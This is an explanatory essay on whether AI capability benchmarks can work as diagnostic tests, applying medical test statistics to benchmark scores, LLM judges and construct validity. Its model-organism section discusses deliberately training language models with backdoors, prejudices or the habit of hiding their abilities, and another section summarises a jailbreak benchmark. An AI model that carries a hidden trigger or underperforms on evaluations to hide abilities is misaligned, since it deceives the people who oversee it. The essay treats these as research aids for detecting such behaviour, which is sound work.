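# Can AI capability benchmarks serve as diagnostic tests of model properties?

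## What does it mean to treat a benchmark as a diagnostic test?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an artificial intelligence (AI) model's answers. Each task is called an item, and might be a multiple-choice physics question, a piece of faulty code to repair or a photograph to label. The score is usually the percentage of items the model got right. Most benchmarks today are for large language models, programs that have learned from large quantities of text to answer prompts in writing. People quote the scores when a new model comes out, and increasingly when they want to know whether a model is dangerous.

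A benchmark score depends on how evaluators choose items, format prompts, query the model and score its responses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, sets out a protocol for these choices. The Network wants evaluators to fix their purpose before they run anything, such as comparing the capabilities of different models or assessing the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks. Comparing models requires knowing which one scores higher, while assessing the risk requires knowing whether a particular model has a dangerous skill, which is much closer to what a doctor wants to learn from a blood test. The guide does not cover how to interpret results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST,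 2026), the US standards agency's notice on its draft guidance, describes benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### The parts of a diagnostic test

Medicine has a settled vocabulary for diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines the target condition as whatever the test should detect, and the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has it. A test that yields a number also needs a threshold, the value at which a result counts as positive. To study a test, researchers apply both the test and the reference standard to the same patients and cross-tabulate the results.

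A benchmark comes with items and a scoring rule. To turn it into a diagnostic test, someone has to name a condition (for instance, "can break into a typical company network without human help"), choose a threshold ("60% or more counts as positive") and find a reference standard, which is often the hardest part for AI models. Bossuyt and colleagues also want researchers to report whether they fixed the threshold beforehand or chose it while exploring the data. This matters for benchmarks too, because a threshold chosen afterwards tends to make the test look more accurate on the cases used to choose it than it would on new ones.

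Once all of this is in place, every model falls into one of four cells:

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above threshold (positive) | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Score below threshold (negative) | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" only means that the test indicates the condition, which may well be bad news. Sensitivity is the share of models with the condition that the test flags. Specificity is the share of models without the condition that it clears:

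$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Both fractions stay within a column of the table. The predictive values run along the rows, and they give the probability that a result of each kind is right:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{negative predictive value} = \frac{TN}{TN+FN}$$

Machine-learning papers use other names for two of these: sensitivity is "recall" and the positive predictive value is "precision".

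The likelihood ratios measure how far a result should move an opinion. Each one compares how probable the result is when the condition is present with how probable it is when the condition is absent:

$$LR^{+} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} \qquad LR^{-} = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

According to the commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a test with a likelihood ratio of 1 is useless because its result is equally likely whether or not the condition is present. Kallner (2017), in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, puts the usual minimum ratio for a positive diagnosis in laboratory medicine at about 3.

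Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Kallner illustrates this with 5,000 cholesterol results to which he attached simulated diagnoses. With the threshold at 4.8 mmol/L, near the top of the range, specificity was about 0.9 but sensitivity was only 0.2. Such a threshold is good for ruling a condition in, because few healthy people cross it, but very poor for ruling it out, because most people with the condition don't cross it either.

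The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. A test no better than chance gives a diagonal line, and a good one gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The essay *the Confusion Matrix is a Matrix of Confusion* (2018) warns that this area depends only on the order of the scores, not their absolute size.

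### A worked example

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a dangerous skill, a base rate of 2%, and a benchmark with a fixed threshold has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The benchmark flags 18 of the 20 models that have the skill and 98 of the 980 that lack it.

| | Has the skill | Lacks the skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Negative | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

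A positive result is therefore right in 18 cases out of 116, or 15.5%, and a negative result in 882 out of 884, or 99.8%. Even though the test is "90% accurate", a model it flags probably lacks the skill.

Odds make the same calculation quicker. The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

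$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Here the odds that the model has the skill are 20/980, or 0.0204, before the test. The positive likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a positive result raises the odds to 0.184, a probability of 0.184/1.184 = 15.5%. The negative likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so a negative result lowers the odds to 0.0023, a probability of about 0.2%.

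Both a positive and a negative result are informative. A flagged model is nearly eight times as likely to have the skill as a model picked at random, which justifies examining it more closely but not announcing that it has the skill. A model that isn't flagged has a 99.8% chance of being harmless, but it already had a 98% chance before the test.

How much a positive result means depends on the base rate. If one model in ten has the condition, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds only to even. If half of them have it, about 90% of the positives from the same benchmark and threshold are correct. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives a similar example. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 10,000 student essays, 100 of them written by an AI. It catches 95 of those and falsely flags about 495 human writers, so only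 about 16% of its accusations are correct. If half the essays were AI-written, the figure would be 95%. Doctors face the same problem when a test moves from specialist clinics to primary care. *MMSE in primary care practice* describes this for a widely used dementia screening test, whose positive results mean less in primary care because fewer of the patients there have any impairment.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) brought this point into psychological testing in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Psychologists at the time used questionnaires and cutting scores to classify patients. Meehl and Rosen argued that such a device is worth using only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would, and they complained that published studies "virtually never reported" those rates. They had also noticed their colleagues doing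 what a later experimental paper, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, describes as equating the sensitivity of a sign with its predictive accuracy. Subjects in that paper's experiments did the same, even when they were trying to be accurate and had supplied the base rates themselves.

The benchmark in the example fails Meehl and Rosen's criterion, because following it gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 models, while ignoring it and calling every model harmless gives the right answer for 980. But the criterion weights all mistakes equally. Calling every model harmless misses all 20 dangerous models, while the benchmark misses two and raises 98 false alarms. Whether catching the other 18 justifies those false alarms depends on how harmful a miss is and how much work it takes to investigate an alarm.

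### Harrell's objection

Some statisticians would rather not start from sensitivity and specificity. Frank Harrell (2017), in *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, objects that both measures take as given what the user does not know. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if the condition is present, but the doctor already has the result and wants the probability of the condition. Harrell compares the usual practice to a baseball announcer who sees a batter get a hit and then tells the audience how likely it is that the batter is left-handed. To make a decision, people need "P(the unknown given the known)". If researchers have followed a proper sample of patients, they can calculate this probability directly (in the example, 18 out of 116) without using Bayes' theorem.

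Harrell also dislikes thresholds. A model that barely passes gets the same label as one that passes by thirty points, although the second result is presumably much stronger evidence. He would estimate the probability of the condition from the score itself and everything else known about the case. The older framework allows part of this, since each score can have its own likelihood ratio, which Kallner notes is the slope of the ROC curve at that point.

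In the discussion below Harrell's essay, Clyde Schechter defends sensitivity and specificity because people use the same test in very different populations. He argues that both measures stay roughly the same, so they can be carried over from the mass screening of healthy people to the confirmation of a suspected case, with only the base rate changing. Another commenter, Steve Pitts, also called the properties of tests more constant than the probabilities for individual patients. Harrell warned him against assuming that sensitivity and specificity are "quite that constant". Bossuyt and colleagues support Harrell's view, treating it as well established that both measures vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had. A study that uses only healthy people for comparison can make a test look better than it will prove in practice. The same could easily happen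 with a benchmark if all the models "without the skill" were small and weak.

Harrell seems right about what a user should want, but his direct method needs a representative sample of cases whose true state is known, and for AI models that sample hardly ever exists. Researchers may have a few models that they deliberately trained to have a condition and a few that they left alone. Because they chose the proportion between the two groups, it can't be used to estimate how common the condition is among models at large. Harrell allows that sensitivity and specificity have a use in retrospective samples of this kind and when the needed data are missing, which is close to the normal case for AI models. It makes sense to keep the two measures, then, provided that anyone who reports them also gives a base rate, or at least a range of plausible ones.

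### A ranking, a level or a sign of a condition

People read benchmark scores in three ways, often without distinguishing them. Suppose one model scores 80% on a set of cybersecurity questions and another scores 70%. Read as a ranking, the scores show that the first model is better at questions like these. Read as an absolute level, the 80% shows that the first model can answer about four such questions in five. Someone may also read the 80% as a sign of a condition and conclude that the model could help a criminal break into a bank. Only this third reading is a diagnosis, and evidence that supports the ranking may not support it.

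The best-known demonstration comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for about a decade researchers competed to build programs that correctly named the contents of its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions for checking the labels. Then they ran more than sixty existing models on the new images.

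Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss that amounts to about five years of progress in the field. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for a point or so. Yet the order of the models barely changed. The old leader came third, in a virtual tie with the new leader, and AlexNet, a famous early model, was 64th both times. A straight line describes the relation well:

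$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If years of competition had merely fitted the models to the old images, gains on the old test should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore suspect that the new images were a little harder, because of small differences in how the workers had judged them.

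They tested how much such differences could affect accuracy by building three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. On a set that matched the original for how often workers had agreed that an image showed the named object, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. It was 3.2 points lower on a set restricted to images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the most often picked images. Average accuracy for the same models therefore varied by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the dominant type of image model at the time) developed after AlexNet.

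This drop in scores is a problem for diagnosis by threshold. Suppose a regulator counted any model scoring 75% or more on ImageNet as positive for some condition. On the old test, PNASNet (82.9%), ResNet-152 (78.3%) and DenseNet-161 (77.1%) are all positive. On the new test they score 72.2%, 67.0% and 65.3%, and no model that Recht and colleagues tested reaches 75%. Sensitivity falls to zero and specificity rises to 100%, because no model tests positive. The area under the ROC curve hardly changes, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which barely changed.

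In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo uses the retest to explain why arguments about benchmarks so often go unresolved. Machine-learning researchers defend the benchmark as a compass, which guides progress by showing whether the latest change was an improvement. Policy researchers attack it as a certificate, which is supposed to establish that a system is ready for use. The retest supports the first use but undermines the second, so both camps can be right about the same number. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) that fit this explanation. Practitioners everywhere used benchmarks to compare models, but those working on products and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

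Koyejo is careful about how far to trust benchmark rankings, calling the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks." The ranking of models held under one change, a new and harder sample of the same task. It may not hold if some developers have trained on the test material or aimed their training at the test, or if the leading models all score near the maximum.

The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A development team that misreads its compass wastes a training run, while a wrong certificate usually harms people who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a score can try the system on itself first. A regulator often cannot, and developers will work towards whatever threshold its rule sets. Koyejo thinks "we mostly do not yet know how to build" the certificate for open-ended AI systems.

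A diagnosis requires at least as much as a certificate does. Even if a model scored 80% on every fair draw of cybersecurity questions, that would not show whether the ability to answer such questions goes with the ability to break into a bank. This is a matter of construct validity, the grounds for taking a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. A ranking can occasionally help. If independent evidence shows that one model on the list has the skill, there is at least reason to suspect that a model scoring well above it under the same protocol has it too, whatever the percentages are.

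## How could a benchmark's sensitivity and specificity be measured?

To measure a benchmark's sensitivity and specificity, researchers need to test it on models whose true condition they have already established in some other way. Doctors call this a diagnostic accuracy study. Suppose again that the condition is the ability to break into a typical company network without human help, and the test is a set of cybersecurity questions with a threshold of 60%.

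### Designing the study

Researchers first define the condition precisely enough that two teams would sort the same models the same way. They have to specify the kind of network, the tools the model gets, the time limit, and how many successes in ten attempts count as having the skill.

Researchers then gather models with and without the skill, preferably by a rule, such as including every model that a dozen named companies released this year. In medicine, the usual rule is to enrol every eligible patient who arrives. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite an analysis in which studies that didn't do this tended to overstate accuracy by 50%. In one of their examples, ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, a study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that chose their patients less strictly reported 100%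 and 92–100%, possibly because they had left out the difficult cases.

Next, the researchers have every model try to break into a replica of a company network, whatever its benchmark score, and record which ones succeed. They fix the 60% threshold before they see any results. The people who run the benchmark shouldn't know which models got into the network, and the people who judge the break-ins shouldn't know the scores. This blinding matters even for a multiple-choice test marked by a program, because somebody still chooses the prompts and the number of attempts, and will probably try harder with a model they believe to be capable.

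Some runs will crash, and some models will refuse to answer. Bossuyt and colleagues want researchers to report how they handled such indeterminate results, because dropping them usually makes the test look more accurate than it is. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a conservative rule, which counts every unclear result as a false negative if the model has the condition and a false positive if it doesn't. In a meta-analysis of heart scans, this rule gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for more lenient ways of handling the same scans.

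Finally, the researchers report sensitivity and specificity, each with a confidence interval. If the benchmark flags 18 of 20 models that have the skill, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of such studies) from about 70% to 97%. If it also clears 18 of 20 models that lack the skill, its specificity has the same estimate and interval. The positive likelihood ratio is then a little over 2 if both values are at the bottom of their intervals, which is below the usual minimum in laboratory medicine, and about 35 if both are at the top. Forty models are therefore too few to tell whether this benchmark is nearly useless or excellent.

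QUADAS-3, a checklist released in February 2026 and described on the University of Bristol's website, helps medical reviewers assess bias in accuracy studies. It introduces an "ideal test accuracy trial", an imagined perfect study against which reviewers judge real ones. A study of an AI benchmark would fall short of that ideal in several ways.

### Establishing the truth

A replica network is about as good a reference standard as AI researchers can hope for, and for many conditions they have nothing like it. For example, they cannot have amateurs try to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model could help them. Researchers have to rely on expert opinion, a milder exercise or another benchmark, all of which are themselves subject to error.

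Mistakes in the reference standard distort the test's measured error rates. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of chest scans for COVID-19 that used a single swab test as its reference standard. The scans appeared to have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25%. Swabs can miss early infections, however, so some of the apparent false positives may have been real cases. But if the test and the reference standard tend to make the same mistakes, the test can look better than it is. This could happen when one set of cybersecurity questions serves as the reference standard for another.

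The choice of reference standard can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the same people annotated the same medical images with and without help from an AI. Without it, their accuracy was 60.4% against the original labels and 78.4% against an independent standard set by radiologists. The effect of the AI's help was statistically significant against the original labels (p = 0.002), but not in the main analysis against the independent standard (p = 0.178).

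Sometimes a benchmark's scores influence the reference standard used to evaluate it, a problem medical researchers call incorporation bias. Suppose a company's safety committee relies partly on benchmark scores to decide which models are dangerous. Checking the benchmark against the committee's decisions would then make it look more accurate than it is.

Verification bias is probably harder to avoid. Testing a model on a replica network is expensive, so a company might do it only for models with high scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, investigators who followed up only the 116 positives would find 18 models with the skill and never learn about the two that the benchmark had missed. Sensitivity would appear to be 18 out of 18 and specificity would appear to be zero, because no model that tested negative would be in the study. They would still get the positive predictive value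 right (18 out of 116), but to learn what a negative result means, they would have to run the expensive test on at least a random sample of the low scorers too.

### Too few models, and often the wrong ones

Even a perfect reference standard would leave few models to study, and many of them are related. Developers release the same model in several sizes, and other companies train it further and publish the result under a new name. Models with a common origin tend to have the same strengths and gaps, so twenty related models provide less evidence than twenty independent ones. Suppose the twenty come from four families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing 20 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, a standard formula from survey statistics, gives the equivalent of fewer than seven independent models.

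A valid confidence interval has to allow for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and had the same problem because comments on one paper are related. It calculated its intervals by drawing random samples of whole papers, rather than individual pairs, 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. Researchers could do the same with whole families of models, although with only four families the interval would still be unreliable.

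Researchers running a small study may also be tempted to compare the most capable models on the market with tiny ones, which almost any test could tell apart. Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. Pavlou and colleagues write that studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately tend to get "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. They cite a review of 184 accuracy studies in which such designs overstated performance about threefold.

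That threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 9/0.111, or 81. If the true ratio is a third of that, 27, sensitivity and specificity are both about 84%. At a base rate of 2%, the probability that a flagged model has the skill then falls from 15.5% to under 10%.

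For a cybersecurity benchmark, the most important models to study are borderline ones, such as a model that uses all the terminology correctly but can't navigate a real network. If the study omits them, its error rates won't apply to the models that regulators are likely to argue about.

Differences in sensitivity or specificity between groups matter less when the likelihood ratios stay the same. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) define a spectrum effect as a change in sensitivity or specificity with the kind of patient. They call it a spectrum bias only when the likelihood ratios change too, because only then does the same result justify a different conclusion. In their study of the cervical smear test in 1,781 women, age, study setting and virus test result all affected the smear's error rates, but not all of them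 affected its likelihood ratios. For a benchmark, this means comparing likelihood ratios across model sizes and families before applying one set of figures to all of them.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores adds another upward bias. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They treated 44,503 people who had completed both a depression questionnaire and an interview as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose the threshold that worked best in each sample. On average, this procedure overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000, while specificity stayed within a point of its true value.

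About one person in ten in these data had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained roughly ten positives. AI researchers often have fewer than ten models with a confirmed dangerous skill, so they are at the bad end of this range. If they can't justify a threshold in advance, they can choose it using some families of models and measure the error rates on others.

### Model organisms as known positives

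Where known positives are scarce, researchers can make them by training models to have a particular condition. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Researchers might train it to flatter its users, or give it a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. This largely solves the problem of the reference standard, because the researchers know which condition they trained into the model.

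Researchers who train a property into a model still need to check that the model learned it as intended. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained medical models to have prejudices, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They measured how often a model gave the biased answer on cases with the triggering detail and on the same cases without it, because a model that diagnoses arthritis in everyone has not learned the prejudice.

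The larger concern is that a model organism, quickly trained by researchers to have a bad habit, may differ a good deal from a model that picked up the habit during ordinary training. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published organisms, all built on the same small Google model, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. They scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means that another AI can't tell the organism's written reasoning from the original's. In another collection, two organisms showed their trained habit equally often, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues also surveyed eleven earlier works on model organisms. All had measured how often the trained behaviour appeared, but none had fully measured general chat quality.

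Such damage can bias a study in either direction. Side effects of the training may make the organism easier to detect, so that a detection method looks better than it is. But Wang and colleagues found that damage made one method, which translates a model's internal activity into words, look worse. Across 19 organisms, the method worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

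Those experiments tested tools that look inside a model, but a benchmark could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose training a model to hide its abilities also destroys some of them. Its score drops, the benchmark flags it, and researchers count this as detecting hiding when the benchmark has only detected the damage. A fair negative case would be a copy of the same model given the same amount of training on harmless material. Gentler training also helps. Wang and colleagues made more natural model organisms by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and by averaging the trained model with the original.

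Even a very natural model organism has a condition that a researcher thought to give it. A test with 95% sensitivity on model organisms detects 95% of the conditions researchers know how to create, but its sensitivity to other conditions could be much lower.

### The prime-number episode

A comparison of two GPT-4 versions shows what happens when a test has positives but no negatives. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. One test asked whether numbers such as 17077 are prime. The March version correctly classified 97.6% of 500 numbers and the June version 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". Many users already suspected that OpenAI had quietly made the model worse, and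 the paper spread fast.

All 500 numbers in the first study were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5, an older model, had switched in the opposite direction. They wrote that "all four models are equally awful". The first study had reported a change in GPT-4's usual guess as a loss of skill.

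Chen and colleagues responded within weeks. A revision of 1 August 2023 added 500 composite numbers, and Chen and colleagues later published the revised study in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. GPT-4's accuracy now went from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, which is what a coin would score. If the results for the original 500 primes stayed the same, the overall figures imply the following:

| GPT-4 version | Primes called prime (sensitivity) | Composites called composite (specificity) | Overall accuracy |
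|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

On these figures the March version does look better, and not just more inclined to answer "prime". Yet it could hardly tell primes from Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team chose its composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called every number with one of those endings composite, and all others prime, would score about 84% on their test. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that this trick wouldn't work.

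The match at 84% doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the trick. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model was only pretending, because it listed the possible divisors and then gave the result without dividing by any of them. The easy composites can't settle whether it used the trick, and healthy controls in a medical study have the same weakness. A useful negative must be a case that a model without the real skill would get wrong.

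### When the judge makes mistakes

It is easy to check whether a number is prime, but many benchmarks ask for open-ended answers, which developers often have another language model grade. This judge is itself a diagnostic test, applied to answers instead of models, and its errors distort the benchmark's score.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports such error rates for a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. The benchmark puts 264 hazardous requests to eight models, both plainly and in disguise, and a panel of AI judges decides which responses are hazardous. Measured against human labels, the judges missed 16.4% of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as hazardous. Maple and colleagues had tuned the judges to miss few hazards,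 which tends to produce more false alarms.

Suppose these rates apply to every model. The judges' sensitivity is then 1 − 0.164 = 0.836 and their specificity is 1 − 0.379 = 0.621. If θ is the true share of hazardous responses, the share that the judges flag consists of the hazardous responses they catch and the safe ones they flag by mistake:

$$p = 0.836\,\theta + 0.379\,(1-\theta) = 0.379 + 0.457\,\theta$$

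A model that gives a hazardous response 2% of the time gets a measured rate of 38.8%, while one that does so 20% of the time gets 47.0%. The second model gives hazardous responses ten times as often, but the measured rates make both models look very unsafe and rather similar.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can run the calculation backwards. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way, by solving the equation for the measured rate:

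$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the second model this gives (0.470 + 0.621 − 1)/0.457, which is again the correct 20%. The corrected rate is less precise, because dividing by 0.457 turns an error of one point in the measured rate into an error of about two points in the corrected one. An error of one point in the specificity has about the same effect, and for the model with a true rate of 2%, the resulting error would be about as large as the rate itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero, which happens as the judge gets closer to guessing at random.

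Maple and colleagues accept that their absolute rates are not precise, but defend using their judges for relative grades. They grade most models on the ratio of the model's rate of hazardous responses to that of a reference model scored by the same judges. They argue that this cancels part of the error that all models share, but add that the error may also vary between models and kinds of attack, and that this part may not cancel.

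Dividing by the reference model's rate does not remove this error well, however, because false alarms add roughly the same amount to every model's rate. If the reference model had a true rate of 2% and another model 20%, the true ratio would be 10, and the second model would get a "Poor" on MLCommons' scale. The measured ratio would be 47.0/38.8, or 1.2, which would get a "Good". The benchmark also reports how much a model's rate rises under attack, and this subtraction works better because the constant 37.9 points cancel out. A true rise of 18 points would still be measured as about 8, though.

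There is good evidence that the published error rates did not hold throughout the benchmark. Judges that flag 37.9% of safe responses can't produce an average much below that, yet the reported averages were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The correction formula turns these into rates of −59% and −42%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives the general condition that the correction is valid only if the measured rate is at least 1 − specificity.

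The most likely explanation is another spectrum effect. The human labels covered 859 responses to 15 requests, most of them labelled by one person. The responses came from jailbreak attacks, and Maple and colleagues say such responses are unusually hard to judge. A plain refusal is much easier to recognise as safe. If the full benchmark contained more plain refusals than the labelled sample did, the judges would have raised far fewer false alarms on it. The published scores would then be less distorted than the worked example suggests, but nobody can calculate how much less from the published error rates.

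The correction can also fail when a judge is too lenient. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that found no defects in a batch of conversations with customer-service agents, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. Only the human reviewers could find the missed defects. A benchmark that relies on an AI judge likewise needs a fresh sample of human-labeled outputs from each model it scores, large enough to estimate both error rates for that model.

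## Do benchmark scores measure the properties they are named after?

A benchmark can grade every answer correctly and still mislead people about a model. Developers test language models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers students can handle on paper. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that a high score on these problems would not predict how a model does with larger numbers, which language models found harder. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of general mathematical reasoning will misjudge the model on those harder problems.

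This is construct mismatch, where a score accurately measures performance on the benchmark's items but misrepresents the property the benchmark is named after. Adding more AIME problems would make the score more precise but would not fix the mismatch.

A benchmark can leave out part of the property it is named after, as AIME does, or require something extra. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured format such as JSON. On these benchmarks, a model that knows the answer can lose the mark by formatting it incorrectly. When a benchmark is used as a diagnostic test, leaving out part of a skill tends to produce false positives, because a model can score well without that part, while extra requirements tend to produce false negatives.

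### Evidence that a test fits its name

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and they look for several kinds of evidence. One is evidence of content validity, which means that the items cover the whole property. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than twenty benchmark suites. In searches for items about writing a function, an AI judge rated 87% of the results relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. These are shares of the search results, not of the whole collection, but a plain keyword search showed the same pattern. Someone who needs a model to write Go can't learn much from a high score for "coding".

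A test has convergent validity when its scores agree with those of other tests of the same property or a closely related one. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on established benchmarks. They also ranked the models on items that their tool had found for the same purpose and that human annotators had judged at least partly relevant. Some rankings stayed similar, and others reversed. On knowledge of Hinduism, the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test fell almost to the bottom when they had to complete a passage of text. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to changes in format and scoring. A ranking of only eight models can shift easily, but a fall from the top to near the bottom is hard to dismiss.

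A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not simply follow scores on tests of properties that theory treats as separate. If a reasoning benchmark and an emotional intelligence benchmark always gave models the same scores, one of the two names would be redundant. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and into narrower ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and 164 on the software engineering index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and 167. The software index therefore seems to add information to the general one, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

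Criterion validity means that scores predict an outcome outside the test. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of using reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms. The buyer ought to check that models with higher reasoning scores are better at tax forms. Criterion validity is the kind of validity closest to diagnosis, because a diagnostic accuracy study tests it with a yes-or-no outcome as the reference standard.

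### Three accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what such evidence has to establish. The classic answer, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave in 1955, is that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. On this account, the developers of a reasoning benchmark should first write down which abilities reasoning should correlate with and which it should be independent of, then check whether the scores fit.

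Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test rather than of the test itself. They wanted test users to set out the argument from score to use and support every step. Suppose a regulator plans to restrict any model that scores at least 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions. The regulator would have to show that the questions sample the relevant knowledge fairly and that models able to answer them can also carry out attacks. Messick counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of its validity, so the regulator would also have to defend the effects of the restriction.

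In 2004, Denny Borsboom and his co-authors proposed a much simpler definition of validity. Under their definition, a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. For a reasoning benchmark to be valid, reasoning ability would have to exist inside the model, and changes in that ability would have to cause changes in the score.

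Freiesleben defends Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models and argues that Borsboom's definition is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in the ways people associate with it. Researchers studying models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick's and Kane's account avoids this difficulty but does little to clarify what "reasoning" means, and Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

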